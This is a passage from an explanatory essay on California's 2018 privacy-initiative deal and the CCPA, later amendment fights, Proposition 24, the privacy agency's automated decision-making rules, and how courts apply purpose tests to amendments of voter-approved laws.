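CalMatters' *Genteel extortion cancels three ballot measures* (2018) compared the 2018 deals to other uses of leverage, such as unions threatening environmental lawsuits unless developers hire union labor, and companies threatening to move jobs out of state unless they get tax breaks. But a union can sue over the next building if a developer breaks its word, and a company can threaten to leave again next year. An initiative's sponsor gives up the threat all at once because, as Capitol Weekly notes, a withdrawal takes effect when the Secretary of State receives the signed notice.

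In return, the sponsor gets a law that is worth having only if legislators leave it alone for years. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a binding promise, but one of them will have reasons to break it later and can't bind itself now. The legislators who make the deal may be sincere, but they can't bind their successors, or even themselves once the companies start lobbying again.

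A sponsor who withdraws an initiative in exchange for a statute runs the risk that the legislature will later repeal it. An immediate cash payment would avoid that risk, but state law forbids it, so companies and legislators can offer only legislation.

Ross worried about this in 2018. Mactaggart was more hopeful, but he told the broadcaster KQED that his optimism "might be the famous last words", because industry would probably try to scale back the new rules.

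A sponsor who expects the legislature to weaken a statute can ask for a stronger one at the outset. In the example, a statute with a 50 percent chance of surviving needs a strength of 88 to be worth 44. At 40 percent it needs 110, which would make it stronger than the initiative, and legislators are unlikely to offer that. The deal then fails, even though both sides would have preferred a milder law that lasted. Companies can therefore lose from the commitment problem too. They might like to promise not to lobby against the statute, but no company can promise this for all the others.

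The sponsor's main protection is the threat to bring another initiative. That means paying for signatures again and usually waiting two years, but the second attempt is less risky than the first because a sponsor who loses still keeps whatever remains of the statute.

Suppose the statute is still worth 49 and a new signature drive costs 5. A second initiative would be worth 90 if it passed, after allowing for survival, which is a gain of 41. With a 60 percent chance of passing, the expected gain is 24.6. That exceeds the total cost of 15, so a second attempt is worthwhile. The companies therefore can't be sure that the deal will prevent another initiative. But the odds may be worse the second time, because voters who already have a privacy law may see less need for another, and only a sponsor with money left can threaten a second initiative.

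### Theories of the initiative threat

Much of the theory comes from work on school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an "agenda setter", an official who alone can propose a budget to the voters and who wants it to be as large as possible. If the voters reject the proposal, they get a fall-back fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Because the offer is "take it or leave it", voters will accept far more spending than they want if the fall-back is bad enough.

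Suppose the median voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The setter can then get a budget of up to 120 if the fall-back is 80, and up to 200 if it is zero. In Oregon, a school district's fall-back depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that, other things being equal, districts with low spending in 1916 would have higher budgets six decades later.

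They suggested that the same model would suit California initiatives, with the sponsor as the setter, because alternatives cost so much to put on the ballot. California had few general privacy rules in 2018, so voters might have accepted a stricter initiative than most of them would have chosen.

But a legislature can improve the fallback before the vote by passing a law. Gerber's *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996) uses a model that includes this move, and her chapter in Bowler, Donovan and Tolbert's *Citizens as Legislators* (1998) gives a simple version. In it, the legislature passes a law or does nothing, an interest group decides whether to pay for an initiative, and the median voter picks the initiative or the fallback, whichever is closer to what he or she wants.

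Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100. The legislature wants 0, the group 50 and the median voter 80, and an initiative costs the group the equivalent of 10 points. The legislature will pass a law at 40. The group could still win an initiative at 50, but the extra 10 points would only cover its costs. If an initiative cost 30, the law would be at 20, and if it cost 50 or more, legislators could ignore the group.

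Suppose the group wants a stricter law than the voters do. The median voter is at 60, the group is at 100, and the cost is again 10. The legislature passes a law at 55. The strictest initiative that could beat it is at 65, which is as far above the median voter as 55 is below, so the group would again gain only enough to cover its costs. A group at 75 would get the same law. In this model, sponsors who already want a much stricter law than the voters do gain nothing by being more extreme.

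The threat of an initiative fails if the legislature's position lies between the group's and the voters'. For example, a company that wants weaker rules than legislators do can't pressure them with an initiative if voters want stronger rules than legislators do.

If everyone knew everyone else's preferences and resources, no group would need to file an initiative, because the legislature would already have passed a law that made it pointless. In practice, sponsors have to show that they are serious by drafting a text, publishing polls, raising money and collecting signatures. Gerber's chapter describes a business coalition that wanted to loosen California's main environmental review law in 1993. The coalition hired a firm known for running ballot campaigns but denied that it was considering an initiative, and the legislature passed reforms. Gerber concedes that no one can know whether the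 threat caused them. She also points out that a group that has done all this preparation for an initiative may find it fairly cheap to continue to the ballot, which makes a late deal harder to reach.

Uncertainty about what voters want can also lead legislators to concede too much. Matsusaka and McCarty, in *Political Resource Allocation* (2001), showed that initiatives always make the median voter better off when representatives are trying to do what voters want. But if representatives have other aims and voters' preferences are uncertain, the threat of an initiative can push policy further from those preferences.

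For example, suppose the existing law is at 10 on the scale and a sponsor wants 100. Legislators don't know whether the median voter is at 20 or 80, so to be safe they pass a law at 50. If the voter is at 20, the new law is 30 points away from what she wants, while the old one was only 10 points away, so the sponsor has won a law that the voters would have refused. Legislators in June 2018 were similarly unsure how the privacy initiative would fare in November.

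### Evidence that threats change laws

Researchers have mostly tested these theories by comparing states that allow initiatives with states that don't. Gerber looked at laws requiring parental consent for teenagers' abortions and found that legislatures in initiative states passed laws closer to what the median voter wanted, after controlling for other differences between the states. Her measure of opinion was rough because it relied on surveys of between 55 and 107 people per state, according to graduate students' notes on the paper (Wikisum's *Legislative response to the threat of popular initiatives*).

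Another study from the same year found no effect. Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin scored each state's public opinion and its policies from liberal to conservative, then asked whether opinion predicted policy better in initiative states. Wikisum's *Gun behind the door* summarizes the dispute that followed. Matsusaka objected that a general score for liberalism does not show which policies voters want, so a stronger link between the two scores need not mean that voters are getting those policies. Hagen and colleagues replied that polls on specific policies exist only for prominent issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and that general ideology is a better guide to obscure ones. Matsusaka's objection seems right, but so does the reply about the limits of polling, since few voters have an opinion about how a privacy law should define "sale".

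A later study that added organized interests to the analysis also concluded that initiatives do not fundamentally change how well policy matches public opinion, according to PoliSciData's *Direct Democracy Doesn't Change How Public Opinion and Policy Align in States*.

*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka 2012) provides the most useful test for this kind of bargain because it separates the effect of threats from the effect of initiatives that pass. It compared policies on nine issues in all 50 states as of 2006. Policy matched majority opinion 47 percent of the time in states without initiatives, 56 percent in states that allowed initiatives but had not passed one on the issue, and 78 percent where voters had passed one.

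After controlling for the size of the majority, income, education and region, Matsusaka estimated that having the initiative available made a match 9 percentage points more likely, and that passing an initiative added another 26 points. On these estimates, the threat of an initiative influences policy, but much less than passing one does.

The estimates are uncertain because the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant, and the evidence for the larger one depended heavily on a single issue, term limits for legislators. Most of the nine issues were social questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and none involved regulating a rich industry that could pay for a long fight.

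The 9 points are probably too low for a qualified initiative like the one in 2018, though the study doesn't measure by how much. Matsusaka's "threat" is the mere existence of the initiative process, including in states where nobody had filed anything. A petition with enough signatures and a deadline three days away is a much stronger threat. Matsusaka also counted three initiatives that legislatures had adopted themselves, without a popular vote, as initiatives that passed. This was reasonable for his purposes, but those cases closely resemble a substitute statute.

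Matsusaka found that losing at the ballot can backfire. When voters rejected a conservative initiative, the state became about 21 percentage points less likely to have the conservative policy than a state without initiatives. Legislators apparently took the defeat as evidence of what voters wanted. The result is tentative because only about one in twenty of the cases involved a failed initiative. Gerber's chapter, by contrast, describes a defeat after which legislators became more active. In 1996 California voters rejected two initiatives to regulate health maintenance organizations, a type of managed health insurer. Legislators introduced at least 27 bills on the subject in the next three months, compared with one in the year before the vote, but none had passed both houses when Gerber wrote. If defeats do backfire, the calculation in the worked example understates the risk of the second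 attempt, because losing could encourage legislators to weaken the statute.

Studies may disagree partly because they average over very different situations. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016), in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, surveyed voters and politicians in the Swiss cantons about ten policies. Direct democracy had no effect on whether policy matched majority opinion when politicians and voters already agreed, but it made a match more likely when they disagreed, and the effect grew as the gap between them widened.

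Robinson (2021) asks why legislators fail to act on popular policies when they answer to the same voters who later pass them by initiative. Leemann and Wasserfallen suggest that elections keep politicians close to voters on the main issues that divide the parties, but much less so on side issues. They expect direct democracy to matter less in the United States, where one left–right division covers most questions. Privacy in 2018 was arguably one of the exceptions. Ross's simpler explanation was that technology and telecom companies had enough money to lobby against any regulation. An initiative, she said, "took the lobbying out of it."

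### What makes a threat credible

A sponsor needs voters who want more change than the legislature does. With enough popular support, money matters less. In the early 1990s Mike Reynolds drafted an initiative to impose life sentences on people convicted of three felonies. The signature gatherers were mostly volunteers, and an early poll put support at 84 percent. The legislature passed an identical law before the vote, and voters still passed the initiative with 72 percent. Companies had almost no part in that bargain.

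A sponsor facing organized opponents must also be able to pay for the autumn campaign, and legislators and companies must believe that it can. Gerber doubted that threats help groups without power, since a group needs the means to win at the ballot before it can benefit from threatening an initiative. The privacy campaign only partly contradicts her. Its sponsors had no standing in Sacramento and wanted no favors there, which Ross thought was a strength, but one of them could contribute $3 million.

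The cost of an initiative depends partly on election laws, and Gerber (1993) concluded in *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives* that the laws affecting this cost do much to determine whether legislators feel constrained. Legislators seem to know this, since some state legislators tried to make direct democracy harder to use after successful campaigns on marijuana, the minimum wage, Medicaid and abortion (Matsusaka 2025).

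The sponsor must also be willing to go through with the vote. A sponsor who would obviously take any deal to avoid a campaign has little bargaining power, however good the polls are. Mactaggart's fear of the campaign was a weakness if the other side knew about it, and a partner like Ross, who preferred to go to the voters, could have helped in the negotiations.

Finally, the threat has to be ready in time. Legislators can simply wait out a sponsor who is still collecting signatures in May.

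## What happened to the privacy law once the initiative was gone

After Mactaggart and Ross withdrew their initiative, companies could ask for changes to the CCPA without risking a stricter law in November. They made their first requests within six weeks, while the CCPA was not due to take effect until January 2020.

### The first clean-up law

More than 30 industry groups proposed over a dozen amendments in an August 6, 2018 letter, *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation*. Some would have fixed mistakes. For example, the drafters of AB 375 had meant to exempt anonymized data but had put the exemption in the wrong definition.

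Other amendments would have changed what the law did. The groups wanted to exclude employees and business customers from the law, and to stop counting inferences about a person, or data about a household or device, as personal information. They wanted to remove consumers' right to see the specific information a company holds about them, one of the few points on which AB 375 had gone further than the initiative. Targeted advertising would not have counted as a sale if the advertiser never learned who the consumer was. Companies would not have had to comply until a year after the Attorney General finished writing regulations, which he could not have started before January 2020.

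To justify these requests, the groups wrote that an employee accused of sexual harassment could ask the company to delete the complaints, and that an abusive spouse could request data about others in the household. These are real problems, but narrow exceptions would have solved them without exempting nearly all data on employees and households.

A week later Consumer Federation of America (2018) and other privacy groups replied that most of the proposals were "substantive in nature", and asked legislators to leave these to the next session. Attorney General Xavier Becerra then sent five complaints. He did not want to give compliance advice to companies he might have to sue, and he needed more time and money to write the regulations. He also wanted consumers to be able to sue over any violation. Dropping that right was the concession that had mattered most to the companies in June.

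The legislature passed the clean-up law, SB 1121, on August 31. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2018) called the amendments "primarily technical", which is broadly right, but both sides gained something. According to *The Significance to Businesses of the California Legislature’s Last-Minute Revisions* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, companies got up to six months' delay in enforcement, until July 1, 2020 at the latest, and wider exemptions for financial and medical data that other privacy laws already covered. The CCPA's ban on local privacy rules took effect immediately, which undercut a privacy measure on San Francisco's November ballot.

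At Becerra's request, legislators made it easier for consumers to sue over data breaches by removing the requirement that they notify the Attorney General. Legislators refused to remove households from the definition of personal information or to exclude employees from the law. A late proposal to exempt data sales for online advertising also failed.

### The 2019 session

Privacy groups tried to use the last full legislative session before the CCPA took effect to win back what the sponsors had conceded. SB 561, which Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced with Becerra's support, would have let consumers sue over any violation and ended the 30 days companies had to fix one. Becerra apparently supported it because his office lacked the resources to enforce the law alone, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed Bill to Expand the CCPA’s Private Right of Action Likely Dead* (2019).

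The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 6–2 on April 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB561* (2019) record. The Appropriations Committee then put it on its "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the committee decides on together. The committee held the bill there on May 16, so the full Senate never voted on it.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 1760 made even less progress. It would have required companies to get people's consent before sharing their data, instead of waiting for them to object. It would also have replaced "sale" with "sharing" throughout the law, which would have answered Ross's complaint about the definition. Wicks pulled the bill in April because members of the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by AB 375's author, Ed Chau, would not support it. "Big tech has apparently privatized the Privacy Committee," Jacob Snow of the ACLU said in a statement published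 by the ACLU of Southern California.

Bills to narrow the law did much better in the Assembly. *CCPA Amendment Update June 2019* (Bae and Greenberg, 2019) lists twelve privacy bills that had passed the Assembly by June, most of them amendments to the CCPA. The table sorts the session's main proposals by their effect on consumers' rights.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
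| AB 25 | Exempt data on employees and job applicants | Narrowing | Passed, for one year and with exceptions |
| AB 874 | Exempt government records, whatever their later use; tighten the definition of personal information slightly | Correction and narrowing | Passed |
| AB 1146 | Exempt data that car dealers and manufacturers share for warranty repairs and recalls | Narrowing | Passed |
| AB 1355 | Fix drafting errors; exempt much business-to-business data for one year; widen the credit-reporting exemption | Correction and narrowing | Passed |
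| AB 1564 | Let online-only businesses take requests by email, without a toll-free number | Narrowing | Passed |
| AB 1130 | Let people sue over breaches of biometric data, passport numbers and similar data | Strengthening | Passed |
| AB 1202 | Make data brokers register with the state | Strengthening | Passed |
| AB 846 | Protect customer loyalty programs from the ban on treating customers differently | Narrowing at first | Stalled after amendment |
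| AB 873 | Narrow "personal information" and widen the exemption for anonymized data | Narrowing | Failed in the Senate |
| AB 981 | Limit deletion and opt-out rights in insurance | Narrowing | Failed in the Senate |
| AB 1416 | Exempt data that companies supply for government programs or sell to detect fraud | Narrowing | Withdrawn in the Senate |
| SB 753 | Exempt some targeted advertising from the definition of "sale" | Narrowing | Failed in the Senate |
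| SB 561 | Let consumers sue over any violation | Strengthening | Held in the Senate |
| AB 1760 | Require consent before sharing data | Strengthening | Pulled in the Assembly |

The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Jackson chaired, did much of the blocking. In July it voted down AB 873, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The author of AB 1416 chose not to bring it to a vote after privacy and immigrant rights groups objected that it would let companies that sell data to the government ignore people's privacy choices. Jackson also negotiated amendments to softer bills. AB 25 would originally have removed employees from the law altogether. The final version still required employers to tell workers what data they collected, let workers sue over breaches, and ended the exemption after a year.

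The California Retailers Association sponsored AB 846 to protect loyalty programs, but in the Senate the bill's author added limits on selling the data that such programs collect. Industry then opposed the bill and some privacy groups supported it, according to Consumer Reports' *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure*. The bill did not pass.

In the last days of the session, the Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and Amazon, tried again to get exemptions for advertising and fraud detection, but legislators refused. Akin Gump's *Taking Stock of CCPA Amendments and Privacy Measures* (2019) reports that legislators also failed to pass a set of health data changes that industry and privacy groups had agreed on.

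The privacy groups called the law "largely intact". They had reason to praise their own work, but National Law Review's *California Legislature Adopts Five Amendments to CCPA, But Largely Rejects Industry Efforts* (2019), written for business lawyers, reached much the same conclusion. Governor Newsom signed the five amendments in October.

The exemptions for employees and business contacts weakened the law most, because they removed most of the rights people had over data that companies collect about them at work. Both were set to expire, while the exemption for government records was permanent.

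Some changes could be read as either correcting the law or weakening it. AB 375 let people sue if stolen data was "nonencrypted or nonredacted", so a company that had encrypted its files might still have been liable for not also blacking out the names. AB 1355 changed "or" to "and". Companies saw this as a correction, and it probably was, but it also reduced the number of possible lawsuits.

The votes suggest that the law was less secure than its survival implies. Clarip's tracker, *CCPA Amendments in 2019* (2019), shows that the Assembly passed AB 873, one of the bills that privacy groups most feared, by 73–0, the same count by which it had passed the CCPA eleven months earlier. That vote would also have cleared the 70 percent threshold in the withdrawn initiative. The law survived because the bill also had to pass one Senate committee, whose chair wanted stronger privacy rules.

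Industry did come back, as Ross had predicted, but privacy advocates were able to fight off the worst attempts to weaken the law, as Mactaggart had expected. The legislature kept the law largely intact but refused to restore anything important that the sponsors had given up.

### Why Mactaggart went back to the voters

On September 25, 2019, twelve days after the legislative session ended, Mactaggart filed a new initiative, which became Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act. In an open letter quoted in AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA*, he complained that lobbying groups had "explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA". He also argued that technology had advanced since 2018, according to Troutman Pepper's *New California Ballot Initiative Aims To Toughen Up CCPA*.

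Although the worst bills had just failed, he seems to have concluded that he could not count on winning the same fight every year. The initiative's findings, in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), include a warning that future legislation could undermine consumers' rights "unless California voters take action". The measure also restricted how legislators could amend the law.

This time Mactaggart took his measure to the vote, but he kept bargaining. In December 2019 the Civil Justice Association of California (2019), a business group that works to limit lawsuits, thanked him for his "collaboration with a broad swath of the business and technology communities" on the text. Opponents of the measure complained in the official voter guide that he had rejected almost every suggestion from 11 privacy and consumer groups.

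Proposition 24 restored some of what the sponsors had conceded in 2018, but not the part that companies disliked most.

| Conceded in 2018 | Under Proposition 24 |
|---|---|
| Right to sue over any violation | Not restored; breach lawsuits extended to stolen email addresses with passwords |
| "Sale" that included sharing data for commercial purposes | Partly restored, through a right to opt out of sharing for advertising across different sites |
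| Penalties without 30 days to cure | Restored |
| Ban on charging more to people who opt out | Not restored; loyalty programs expressly allowed |
| Names of the companies that buy data | Not restored |

Proposition 24 also went beyond the 2018 initiative. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's voter analysis, *Proposition 24* (2020), people could correct wrong information and limit the use of "sensitive" data such as health records and account passwords. Fines for violating children's rights, even unintentionally, could reach $7,500. A new California Privacy Protection Agency would write regulations and investigate companies, with at least $10 million a year from the state. That partly answered Becerra's complaint about resources, because the agency would not depend on penalties for its income.

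Other changes favored businesses. The law would cover fewer companies because the data threshold rose from 50,000 to 100,000 consumers or households and no longer counted devices. The exemptions for employees and business contacts, due to expire in January 2021, would continue until 2023.

### The fight among privacy advocates

Ross led the campaign against the measure. She told CalMatters that it "undermines and weakens the rights that we have today", while Mactaggart said he was "gobsmacked" that she opposed something so much better than existing law. The ACLU, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of California sided with her. Consumer Watchdog, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports supported Mactaggart, as did Hoofnagle, who had advised both Ross and Mactaggart in 2018.

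The opponents mainly objected to three things:

- **Paying for privacy.** A shop could refuse a loyalty discount to a customer who would not let it sell her data. Snow argued that this would fall hardest on poorer people, who have most reason to take the discount. Consumer Reports replied that the CCPA already allowed such programs, so the measure missed an opportunity but did not make things worse.
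- **Opting out.** People would still have to object to each company's use of their data. A browser can send every website a signal to stop selling it, but opponents read the measure as letting companies ignore the signal if they posted a "do not sell" button. Hoofnagle thought companies hated those buttons enough to obey the signal.
- **Enforcement.** Consumers still could not sue over most violations. EFF, which stayed neutral, argued that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation, and that businesses can gain too much influence over any agency's decisions.

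EFF also found smaller steps backward that few voters are likely to have noticed. For example, a company could refuse to delete data it said it needed for "security and integrity", and the law would no longer protect a faceprint unless the company used it, or meant to use it, to identify someone. Yet EFF counted the end of the cure period and the new rights over sensitive data as progress. Its verdict was "a mixed bag", which seems fair.

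Much of the dispute arose because the two sides compared Proposition 24 with different laws. It was probably an improvement on the CCPA as it stood, chiefly because of the agency and the rules on sharing, but it looked like another compromise with the companies when compared with the 2018 initiative or the law the ACLU wanted. Opponents could also reasonably fear that a voter-approved compromise would be hard to replace with something better, although supporters insisted the legislature would remain free to strengthen it.

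The technology companies stayed out of the campaign. The Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association had testified against the initiative at a legislative hearing, but once it was on the ballot they took no formal position and spent nothing. By October 2020 Mactaggart had put in $5.5 million, and the opposition had raised $48,000. Ross, who had hoped the industry would help fund her, concluded that companies had got what they wanted in private talks. CalMatters suggested that fighting privacy had become politically untenable after Facebook's experience in 2018. Both explanations may be true. Mactaggart never faced the expensive campaign he had dreaded in 2018, and he had left out the private right of action, the provision most likely to provoke one.

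Voters passed Proposition 24 with about 56 percent of the vote. The measure delayed workers' rights, as opponents had predicted, but the 2019 exemptions for workers and business contacts ended in January 2023 because the legislature did not renew them.

### How the automated decision-making rules shrank

Proposition 24 left many details to the new agency. It required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making, which includes using software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job or a loan. But the law did not define the term, as the IAPP pointed out, so the agency had to choose how much the rules would cover.

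Its first draft, of November 27, 2023, defined automated decisionmaking technology to include any system that used computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes Draft Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses would have had to tell people about these systems and explain them on request. People could have opted out of high-impact decisions, and of profiling at work, at school, in public places and for behavioral advertising, according to EPIC's *California Privacy Agency Releases Draft Rules for Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that followed the rules closely.

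By then Mactaggart had a vote on them, because Attorney General Rob Bonta had appointed him to the agency's five-member board in October 2022. Mactaggart said at the time that he looked forward to working to "uphold and strengthen privacy laws". According to Consumer Watchdog, he was the first board member to object to the draft, arguing that it went further than the statute allowed and burdened businesses too much.

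The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed the draft, as did Governor Newsom and a number of legislators. They argued that the rules would be expensive, might stifle innovation and would usurp the authority of the legislature, which was considering its own AI bills, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* (2025).

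The board made its main cuts in April 2025. It narrowed key definitions and dropped the limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and for training AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Mactaggart warned that if the board passed the rules, it would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties". In early May the board voted unanimously for a revised draft that covered only technology that would "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Agency staff estimated that the revisions would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million.

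Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager reads the ranking before choosing ten to interview. The first draft of the rules covered that software because it helped the manager decide. Under the revised rules, the employer can argue that the ranking is only advice. Critics called this a loophole. The final text narrows it somewhat. For the software to be exempt, the manager must understand the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to decide otherwise. But applicants will rarely be able to tell whether the manager met those conditions.

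Brandie Nonnecke, another board member, worried about the looser rules on risk assessments, in which companies examine the dangers of their own data use. Companies could be "writing the exam by which they're graded", she said in remarks published by Stocktonia. She still joined the 5–0 vote for the final rules on July 24, 2025. Industry groups and California residents criticized the rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025).

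The cuts applied to proposed rules, so nobody lost an existing right. The adopted rules still added duties, including cybersecurity audits and protections against fully automated decisions in lending, housing, health care, work and education. The threat of lawsuits was a legitimate reason for caution, because a rule protects nobody if a court strikes it down. Mactaggart's position also fits his own initiative, under which officials are to strengthen privacy while "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation".

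Still, opponents of the first draft got much of what they wanted without amending the law. Proposition 24 limited what the legislature could do by statute, but it did not stop legislators or the governor from pressing the agency to choose a narrower definition. The governor and legislative leaders also appoint four of the five board members who make that choice. The parts of the bargain that Mactaggart had written into the statute fared better. For example, people can still opt out of advertising based on tracking across different companies' sites because Proposition 24 itself gives them that right.

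### New laws and enforcement through 2026

The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

The legislature, meanwhile, has added to the privacy law. Since January 2026, the Delete Act of 2023 has let Californians send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to start processing these requests in August. The act fills a gap in AB 375, whose right to deletion did little against companies that had bought data elsewhere. It also builds on the broker registry that legislators created in 2019 while arguing over how far to narrow the CCPA.

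In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which gives browser makers until January 2027 to offer a setting that signals websites not to sell or share the user's data. He had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier. Regulators had already required businesses to honor such signals, so the opponents' fear in 2020 that companies could ignore them did not come true.

Enforcement has been more modest. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the Attorney General's first public case under the CCPA, partly for failing to honor opt-out signals. The privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million that September. Under the initiative that Mactaggart and Ross withdrew, 1,350 consumers with one violation each could have claimed as much as Tractor Supply paid.

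## How firmly a voter-approved law binds the legislature

In 2019 the Assembly voted 73–0 for a bill to narrow the CCPA's definition of personal information, but one Senate committee stopped it. Since voters passed Proposition 24 in 2020, such a bill would also have to satisfy the initiative's amendment clause, and opponents could ask a court to strike the bill down.

### From "voters only" to a simple majority

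In *People v. Kelly* (2010), the California Supreme Court described how awkward it can be to change an initiative that has no amendment clause. Until 1946, legislators believed they had no clear power even to propose an amendment to the voters. People who wanted to change a 1922 initiative on chiropractors had to gather signatures for new initiatives, which voters rejected in 1934 and 1939. Between 1960 and 2002, the legislature proposed seven changes to the same law, and voters approved them all.

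California is unusually strict about letting its legislature change voter-approved statutes. The court counted 21 states where voters can pass statutes by initiative, and in 12 of them the legislature can amend or repeal those statutes like any others. Most of the other nine require a waiting period or a supermajority.

Most sponsors in California therefore give the legislature some power to amend their initiatives. Of the 107 initiative statutes that qualified for the ballot between 1976 and 2006, 78 allowed amendments, though none allowed the legislature to repeal the law. Experienced drafters know that a complicated law will need corrections. The table runs from the strictest rule to the loosest.

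| Law | What the legislature needs | Votes (Assembly, Senate) | Limit on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate Use Act (1996), on medical marijuana | Majority, then voter approval | 41, 21 | None |
| Proposition 22 (2020), on app-based drivers | Seven-eighths | 70, 35 | Must be "consistent with" the law and further its purpose |
| Proposition 103 (1988), on insurance rates | Two-thirds | 54, 27 | Only "to further its purposes" |
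| Proposition 24 (2020), on privacy | Majority | 41, 21 | Must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the law |
| AB 375 (2018), an ordinary statute | Majority | 41, 21 | None |

The privacy initiative that Mactaggart and Ross withdrew, with its 70 percent threshold, would have come between Propositions 22 and 103.

A high vote threshold lets a minority of legislators block changes, but it does little once an industry has persuaded nearly all of them. The Assembly's 73 votes in 2019 would have met even Proposition 22's threshold in that house. The purpose test applies no matter how many legislators support a bill, but someone has to sue and win to enforce it.

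A drafter can also write an amendment clause that lets legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it. A purpose test has roughly this effect if the law's purpose is to protect somebody. How well the test works depends on how strictly judges read it, and most of what is known about that comes from two disputes over car and business insurance.

### How courts apply the purpose test

Proposition 103 required insurers to cut their rates to at least 20 percent below November 1987 levels, and then to get the state Insurance Commissioner's approval for any later changes. The initiative covered surety insurance, in which a company promises to pay if someone else fails to meet an obligation, for example, if a contractor doesn't finish a building. Amwest, a surety company, sued the day after the election.

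Amwest and four other surety firms also lobbied the legislature for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and in 1990 both houses passed one unanimously. Voter Revolt, the group that had written the initiative, joined Amwest's lawsuit to argue that the exemption did not further the initiative's purposes.

In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), Amwest wanted the court to defer to the legislature on whether the exemption furthered the initiative's purposes, while Voter Revolt wanted the court to decide that question afresh. Justice George took a middle position. The court would presume that the legislature had acted within its powers, and would uphold the exemption if "by any reasonable construction" it furthered those purposes. George thought that if judges simply deferred, future drafters would be afraid to give the legislature any power to amend, and even small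 mistakes would go uncorrected.

This sounds like an easy test to pass, but the exemption failed it. Amwest made three main arguments:

- **Clarification.** The legislature had said it was only making clear whether the initiative covered surety insurance. George replied that the initiative plainly did, so the exemption changed the law.
- **No need for regulation.** Surety rates were already stable and reasonable. But the voters wanted the commissioner to check rates in advance to prevent future abuses, and an exemption did not help with that.
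- **Saving effort.** The commissioner could concentrate on car insurance. George answered that voters had chosen to give the commissioner more work. Surety was also less than 1 percent of the business concerned, so the saving would be tiny.

All seven justices agreed that the exemption was invalid. The ruling cleared the way for about $100 million in premium reductions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). George stressed that the court was not asking whether the exemption was good policy.

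The result depended on how the court described the initiative's purposes. Proposition 103 stated general aims of protecting consumers, encouraging competition and keeping insurance fair and affordable. An exemption for a competitive business with stable prices could arguably fit those aims. But George also looked at what the initiative did and at the official voter guide, and found two purposes that were more concrete, cutting all the covered rates and making insurers get approval before changing them. Almost any exemption would conflict with those two purposes.

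The second case was about refunds. In 1989 the California Supreme Court had struck down the part of Proposition 103 that barred rate increases in the first year unless an insurer was close to insolvency. Insurers could then charge more while they waited for a decision, but they had to refund any excess. In 1993 the legislature told the commissioner to give insurers full credit for the taxes and agents' commissions they had paid on those premiums.

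Justice Croskey quoted an example of the effect in *Proposition 103 Enforcement Project v. Quackenbush* (1998). An insurer that could lawfully charge $800 for a policy charges $1,200, so it owes the customer $400. On that $400, it has already paid its agent a 20 percent commission of $80 and the state $9.48 in premium tax. If the insurer can deduct both from the refund, the customer gets back about $310, and the agent and the state keep the rest of the overcharge.

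The commissioner, Charles Quackenbush, defended the 1993 law by arguing that it did not amend the initiative, because it changed only one item in his own formula for calculating refunds. Croskey disagreed, reasoning that the initiative had left that formula to the commissioner, so a statute dictating part of it took something away from the initiative. The legislature could not use an indirect route to make a change it was forbidden to make directly.

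Quackenbush also argued that the law was at worst neutral toward the initiative's purposes. Croskey wrote that this was not enough, because the voters had required amendments to further those purposes. He found that the initiative's overall aim was to give customers the largest refunds the Constitution allowed, and a law that made refunds smaller could not further it. The appeals court struck the law down, and the state supreme court declined review. Croskey did not always favor such challenges, and had dissented when his court struck down the surety exemption a few years earlier.

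In both cases, the legislature stated in its bill that the change furthered Proposition 103's purposes. The judges treated this statement as an argument they could reject. Drafters therefore can't protect a weakening amendment just by including such a statement.

But the surety exemption was law for more than five years before the supreme court struck it down, and the law on refunds lasted nearly five. While the refund law was in force, Quackenbush was using it to settle with insurers. Harvey Rosenfield, whose group brought the case, said it would cost consumers up to $600 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 103 Author Sues to Halt Insurance Plan*.

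The sponsors also could not rely on the state to defend the initiative. The Attorney General argued for the surety exemption. An earlier commissioner had opposed that exemption, but a later one, Quackenbush, sided with the legislature over refunds. The purpose test worked because the sponsors still had an organization and lawyers years after the election. Consumer Watchdog's *Amendments to Prop 103* (2026) still cited the *Amwest* ruling almost four decades after the vote. The same clause would probably protect an initiative less if its sponsor disbanded the campaign after the election.

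### What counts as an amendment

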